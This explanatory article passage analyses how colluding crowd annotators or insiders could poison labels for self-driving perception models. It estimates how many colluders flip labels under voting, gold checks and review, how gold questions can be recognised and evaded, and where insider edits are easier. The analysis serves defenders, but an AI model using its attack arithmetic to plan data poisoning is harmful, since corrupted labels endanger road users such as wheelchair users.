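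The accuracy table by class still shows a sign of the attack, which is the corrupted model's 0% accuracy on wheelchair users. But that row covers only ten images, so the result is easy to attribute to chance. If the attackers falsify all 100 labels, the row disappears. Requesters should therefore check the number of test images in each class as well as the model's accuracy on them.

Honest labels show how much a score can depend on who made the test set. Penquitt and colleagues took detectors that had trained on KITTI's original labels and scored them against both the original and the new ones:

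| Detector | Original KITTI labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| RT-DETR-L, trained on KITTI | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| Grounding DINO, not trained on KITTI | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Grounding DINO went from last place to first. Much of the change comes from small objects and regions that were deliberately excluded from the original labels, so errors don't explain all of it. But the detectors trained on KITTI had learned to leave out the same things, which raised their scores on the original test labels.

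Larson and Leach made a cleaner comparison by training the same classifier on the original and on the corrected labels for their documents. On 1,002 documents from other sources, which they had labeled separately, it scored 89.8% with the original training labels and 97.3% with the corrected ones. Its score of 93.1% on the original test set did not indicate that correcting the training labels could add 7.5 points.

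A small independent test set is enough to expose total failure on a group. A model that normally recognises 85% of wheelchair users would miss three in a row only 0.3% of the time. The requester has to include people from that group in the test set, and the test will reveal a backdoor only if the pictures contain its trigger, such as an umbrella held overhead.

The labels must also come from different people, and hiring another vendor does not guarantee that. Workers can hold accounts on several platforms, and both vendors may use the same subcontractor. The requester's employees are a safer choice for a set this small, provided they label the pictures without seeing the crowd's or the model's answers.

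### What standards and the law require

The European Union's AI Act covers both bad labels and deliberate attacks. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires suitable practices for annotation and labeling, and training and test data that are as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data, which it calls data poisoning. Neither article mentions annotators as possible attackers, though a deliberately false label counts as manipulation.

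These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act as adopted in 2024, however, leaves cars to the EU's rules for approving vehicles, and the European Commission is to take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules.

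For cars, the more specific text is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800. It addresses the risk that safety-related systems using AI in series-production vehicles behave unsafely. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, turns the ISO guidelines into a process that runs from data collection through annotation to maintenance and includes an analysis of how dataset flaws could create hazards. This approach treats a wrong label as a defect whatever its cause. It can lead a manufacturer to check labels thoroughly, but an attacker may find it easy to predict a check designed for accidental errors.

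ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, requires manufacturers to identify what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, rate the risk and decide how to treat it. They must also agree with suppliers on who is responsible for what. The standard does not prescribe particular technical measures or set specific rules for training labels. The analysis therefore covers malicious annotators only if the manufacturer lists the labels among the things that need protection.

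## How many coordinated annotators it takes to corrupt a whole pipeline

Jha and colleagues, who designed the FLIP backdoor, argue that colluders can easily mislabel a dataset without anyone noticing, because crowd workers vary in quality and their labels are noisy anyway. They do not test this. Noise may help a false label escape notice, but the label also has to win a vote, and a model has to learn from it. The argument that a few coordinated annotators are enough to corrupt a pipeline has six premises, some much better supported than others.

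| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The attackers get accounts | Journalism about one platform; attack studies assume it |
| They receive enough target items | Calculation from the assignment rule |
| Their answers survive aggregation | Calculation, and experiments with simulated attackers |
| They pass the gold checks | Calculation, and replays of old crowd work |
| Later checks miss the false labels | Calculation for random samples, experiments on small images for software audits |
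| The model learns the falsehood and testing doesn't show it | Experiments for the learning, mostly assumption for the testing |

Multiplying six separate probabilities would be a mistake, because a larger share of the pool makes almost every premise easier to satisfy at once.

### Getting accounts and reaching the targets

Tahmasebian and colleagues say that the attacks they study start after someone has created or compromised several workers. Evidence that someone can do this comes mainly from AlgorithmWatch. One man offered its reporters access to an Indian account for $25, and the team manager in Kenya had at least 40 accounts. In a pool of 100 annotators, 40 colluding accounts would win a majority vote on 140 of 400 target images.

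But Outlier had blocked all 40, and the workers in that trade mostly described training chatbots. A single account is cheap to buy, but controlling a large share of a pool is either expensive or conspicuous. A vendor with 100 people labeling street scenes may know them by name. An open platform with 10,000 workers doesn't, but a tenth of its pool is 1,000 accounts.

Suppose the attacker does get into a pool of 100. The requester has 20,000 images, 400 of which show a wheelchair user, and randomly assigns each image to three annotators. Each annotator then labels 600 images, including about 12 that show a wheelchair user. Ten colluders together supply about 120 of the 1,200 answers on wheelchair users, and they can't choose which ones.

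If workers choose their own tasks, two accounts can take two of the three places on every target image and flip all 400 labels. They would have to find the targets and claim them before honest workers filled the places. Capping each account at 200 tasks a day would only spread the attack over two days, so a requester who wants to rule it out has to assign the images to workers.

### What ten, thirty and fifty colluders can flip

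Assume that honest annotators label every target correctly and that colluders always call it a cyclist. With m colluders among N annotators, the chance of a false majority on an image with three labels is

[C(m, 2) × (N − m) + C(m, 3)] / C(N, 3).

For ten colluders among 100, this is (45 × 90 + 120) / 161,700 = 2.6%, or about 10 of the 400 targets. If a colluder's reliability weight is high enough to outvote two honest annotators, one colluder per image is enough, and the chance becomes

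1 − C(N − m, 3) / C(N, 3),

which is 27%, or about 109 targets. With a single annotator per image, the chance is simply m/N. The table gives the expected number of flipped targets before any gold check or review.

| Colluders among 100 | Majority of three | One colluder outweighs two honest annotators | One annotator per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 24 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 109 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 197 | 80 |
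| 30 | 85 | 265 | 120 |
| 50 | 200 | 352 | 200 |

Majority voting cancels most of a small group's false answers. Of the 120 false answers from ten colluders, 99 fall on images where two honest annotators outvote the colluder. While the group is small, the number of flipped labels grows roughly with the square of its size, so tripling the group from ten to thirty flips more than eight times as many.

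The column for weighted votes is the strongest evidence that an honest majority may not be enough to protect the labels. For the attack to work, however, the honest annotators must look mediocre on the rest of the dataset, and the weights must not come from a full confusion matrix with a row for wheelchair users.

Experiments support the claim that colluders can corrupt aggregated labels, but the attackers were simulated. Ueda and colleagues added colluders to real crowd answers until half of all labels came from colluders, and accuracy fell on every dataset. The colluders answered every item and agreed on a randomly chosen label, so they were right half the time on two-class questions. A careful attacker would do more damage with each answer, but couldn't answer every item if items were assigned at random. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a 2024 review, describes collusion as a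 particularly challenging setting that only a few recent works have tackled.

### Changing the gold checks

Gold questions could remove the colluders before they do any harm. The next table changes only the gold questions, with the same majority vote and ten colluders as before. It assumes that the requester discards all the work of anyone who fails and has the remaining annotators redo it.

| Gold check | Colluders left | Honest annotators left | Targets flipped |
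|---|---|---|---|
| 19 random questions, 70% to pass | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 19 random questions, one miss fails, honest annotators miss 5% | 7 | 34 | 28 |
| 19 random questions, one miss fails, honest annotators miss 0.5% | 7 | 82 | 6 |
| Ten extra questions on wheelchair users with their own 70% mark | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| The same ten, but the colluders recognise them | 10 | 90 | 10 |

Removing annotators who miss any gold question can nearly triple the damage from collusion. Colluders answer everything except the targets correctly, so they pass more often than honest annotators who make ordinary mistakes, and their share of the pool rises from 10% to 17%. The rule helps only if honest annotators almost never miss a gold question.

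Test questions about the targeted class stop the attack completely, as long as the requester has guessed the class and the group hasn't learned to recognise the test pictures. The requester must also act on the results, or all ten colluders will keep working. Futurism reported that Scale AI's spammers often got paid anyway.

### Changing the review

With the ordinary 19-question gold check restored, the same ten colluders face different kinds of expert review. In this scenario, the reviewers are trusted and always right.

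| Review | False target labels left, majority vote | False target labels left, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 109 |
| Random 5% of images | 10 | 104 |
| Random 10% of images | 9 | 98 |
| Every image on which annotators disagreed | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Reviewing every disagreement works well against ten colluders because they seldom make up all three annotators on an image. The review also cancels the advantage of a high reliability weight, since a colluder who overrules two honest annotators has still disagreed with them. If honest annotators err on 5% of ordinary images, the reviewers would have to check about 2,600 images, 13% of the dataset. Even with this review, 30 colluders would get 10 false labels through and 50 would get 48.

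If each image gets one label, a second annotator could check that label, with the power to reject false labels but not rewrite them. This would cut the 40 flips to about 4, assuming honest checkers catch every false label.

A software audit is harder to put into the table because its success depends on the classes involved. Dey and Islam propose estimating this in advance by counting the images of one class that an attacker could relabel as another without standing out. An image counts if at least half of the images most similar to it already carry the new label. Among the 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10, 265 could pass as cats. No truck could pass as a deer, and that was the only pair of classes for which their audit removed the backdoor completely. Since only one of their four pairs had a count of zero, this is a promising clue more than an established rule, and nobody has published the count for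 wheelchair users and cyclists.

Attackers can plan around an audit, but in Dey and Islam's results, doing so made the attack much less effective. When the attacker chose only flips that would escape the audit, the success rate of the dog attack fell from 95% to below 30%, even before the defender removed anything. The attacker adapted only the choice of labels to flip, so one who redesigned the whole attack around the audit might see a smaller drop.

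### Whether the model learns it and testing misses it

If ten colluders win the vote on 10 images, 97.5% of the target labels are still correct, and there is no experimental evidence that a model would fail on the target group at that error rate. If they win 109 images under weighted voting, 27% of the labels are wrong. That could reduce accuracy somewhat, but the correct label is still the most common one. To make half of the labels wrong, the attacker needs 50 colluders under majority voting or 21 under weighted voting.

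Liezenga and colleagues object that testing would expose a detector that fails on a whole class. This depends on correct test labels, but under random assignment, colluders could hardly corrupt enough of them to hide the failure. If the same pool labels a test set containing 100 wheelchair users by majority vote, ten colluders flip about three of the labels. Even 50 colluders would leave about 50 wheelchair users correctly labeled, and a model that classified them all as cyclists would score zero on them.

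So the objection holds for a class whose accuracy is reported separately, but is much weaker for an unmeasured subgroup or a backdoor. An attacker who targets either of those doesn't need to influence the test labels, though outvoting the honest annotators on the training labels is no easier.

### People needed and labels needed

Tahmasebian and colleagues point out that research on poisoned training data counts corrupted records, while research on crowdsourcing counts malicious workers. Both report a percentage, and the two percentages can differ by a factor of hundreds. Here are some of the attacks on the same 20,000 images:

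| Attack | Malicious share of annotators | False share of answers | False share of final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten colluders, majority vote | 10% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Ten colluders, weighted vote | 10% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Fifty colluders, majority vote | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Two colluders who choose their tasks | 2% | 1.3% | 2% |
| One employee who edits the finished file | 0% | 0% | 2% |

A poisoning rate such as 1% is a poor guide to how many annotators an attack needs. If the attacker wants only wheelchair users mislabeled, corrupting 1% of the labels takes half the annotators under random assignment and majority voting.

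FLIP succeeded almost every time with 1,000 flipped labels on CIFAR-10, but it needs to flip the labels of particular images. Suppose 100 annotators had labeled the 50,000 training images, with three annotators per image, and ten of them colluded. By chance, the ten would hold a majority on about 1,290 images, but only about 26 of these would be among the 1,000 FLIP needs. Even 150 well-chosen flips succeeded only 12% of the time.

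The umbrella attack on object detectors doesn't require such precise choices, because every person under an umbrella is a target. Zhao and colleagues found that the success rate levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training set was poisoned, which is about 1,065 images, or 60% of the 1,779 they relabeled. If images were assigned at random and labels were decided by majority vote, colluders would have to make up about 57% of a large annotator pool to mislabel 60% of the targets.

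Zhao and colleagues assume that the user outsources the annotation and audits the data, but their attacker relabels every match in the training set. Such an attacker is much more like a corrupt vendor, or someone inside one, than a handful of its workers.

### Costs, motives and easier routes

Bribing annotators would not cost an attacker much. Penquitt and colleagues paid a crowd provider in India €4.50 per annotator-hour for 5,000 hours, a total of €22,500. Bribes that doubled the pay of a tenth of such a workforce would cost €2,250, and bribing half of it at the same rate would cost €11,250. Colluders who label 98% of their images correctly also keep earning their normal pay.

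Keeping the plot secret is harder. If a third of workers agreed, as in the bribery experiment by Lasecki and colleagues, an attacker would have to approach 30 people to recruit ten. If each of the 20 who refused had a 10% chance of telling the requester, the plot would stay secret only 12% of the time. Approaching all 100 annotators would yield about 33 colluders, who would flip about 101 of the 400 targets. Using duplicate accounts avoids refusals, but the attacker has to get past the identity checks repeatedly.

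An employee with write access to the dataset can change all 400 labels alone, after the votes, gold checks and review are over. Editing the instructions could be even easier, if they are as exposed as the Scale AI files that TechRepublic described. If someone added a sentence telling annotators to label wheelchair users as cyclists, honest annotators would cast the false votes, and they would all agree. Someone would probably question such an odd rule, but a subtler one might pass.

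Recruiting annotators makes little sense for an attacker who can change the final labels directly. Its main advantage is that the false labels come from answers that annotators actually submitted. A requester who keeps every annotator's original answers can recompute the final labels and detect any that an insider changed, but labels that colluders won by vote will match. Annotators also need no privileged access, and a large crowd may be more anonymous than a small team of engineers.

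Workers have grievances that could give them a motive. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites a 2025 Equal Times report on people in the Philippines whom Scale AI employed to label data for Google's self-driving division. They said they earned less than the legal minimum wage and had no health insurance or paid leave. SOMO also describes a January 2026 strike in Dublin at Covalen, which does AI training work for Meta.

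These workers complained and went on strike, and SOMO's account contains no sign of sabotage. An angry worker would also have little reason to mislabel only wheelchair users. If ten protesters falsified everything, they would win about 2.6% of all majority votes, scattered over the whole dataset, and would soon be caught through ordinary gold questions. A rival company or a hostile state would have more reason to mount a careful, targeted attack, and would also be most able to place or pay an insider.

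### The missing end-to-end test

No published study appears to have tested real colluding annotators against working quality control and then trained a perception model on the resulting labels. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes the closest thing to a live attack, which took place that year. Members of the online group Anonymous were rigging Time magazine's poll of influential people when Time added reCAPTCHA, which asked each visitor to type two distorted words. One word had a known answer and served as a gold question. The other was a scanned word that software had failed to read, and visitors' answers became its label.

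The group planned to type the known word correctly and give the same obscene answer for every unknown one. They had learned to tell the two apart by sight, so using the known word as a gold question did not stop them. If enough false labels got into the database, their automatic voting programs could use them. The core team had about a dozen people, some of whom spent more than 40 hours typing.

Luis von Ahn, who led reCAPTCHA, replied that the attack did not work. His system served more than 400 million tests a week and sent each word to several random users, while the group had submitted about 200,000 answers. He estimated that the group would have needed at least a hundred times as many to have any effect, and said other safeguards would still have hindered it.

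His estimate fits the odds. If all 200,000 answers had arrived in one week, the group would have supplied 0.05% of the total, and the chance that three random users were all members would have been about one in eight billion. With a hundred times as many answers from the group, the chance would have been one in 8,000. Von Ahn had an interest in saying his product was safe, and the group soon gave up on the plan and typed its votes by hand. Still, the episode is evidence that random assignment in a huge crowd can stop people who have already beaten the gold check.

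The agreement check in *Brexit Means Brexit* caught workers on a real platform, though none of them was trying to look reliable. After others redid their work, agreement in the two affected batches rose from below 0.75 to 0.866 and 0.908.

*Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) measures a model's performance, using simulated annotators on small datasets such as breast cancer records. The model's ability to rank cases fell considerably only when a large proportion of the adversarial annotators consistently flipped the correct label. This result is reassuring about crude sabotage but is little evidence about annotators who deliberately mislabel only a rare group. Shahzad and colleagues tested a complete collision-avoidance system with detectors trained on different amounts of poisoned data, but their attack also needs altered images.

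| Study or episode | People who gave false labels | Quality control | Trained perception model |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA attack | Real and coordinated | Known words, several users per word, other filters | No |
| *Brexit Means Brexit* | Real but careless | Approval record, agreement check | No |
| Miao and colleagues | Simulated, added to real answers | Dawid-Skene | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | None; the researchers changed the labels | None on the labels | Yes |
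| Shahzad and colleagues | None; the researchers changed images and labels | None on the labels | Yes |

An experiment could fill the gap without endangering anyone. Researchers would build a private set of street scenes that no vehicle will ever use, and have a separate team establish the true labels. They would hire 100 annotators through an ordinary vendor, with the vendor's and workers' consent, and secretly ask a random few to mislabel one kind of object. Quality-control staff would know that an attack was possible, but not whether one was under way, who was involved or what the target was.

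The researchers should vary the number of colluders from none to 50, assigning images at random in some runs and letting workers choose them in others. After each run, they would train the same detector several times and test it on the independently labeled images. They would record how many target labels flipped, how many colluders the staff caught and how many honest workers the staff wrongly blocked. They would also ask the staff whether they would have approved the model for use.

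Five group sizes, two assignment rules and three repeats make 30 runs. At the earlier price of $3,600 for three labels on each of 20,000 images, they would cost $108,000, not counting experts and computing. Even a single run would test the calculation, which predicts about 10 flipped targets, give or take three, for ten colluders under random assignment and majority voting. If the run produced 50, either honest annotators make the same mistakes as the attackers far more often than the calculation allows, or the colluders found a way around the random assignment.
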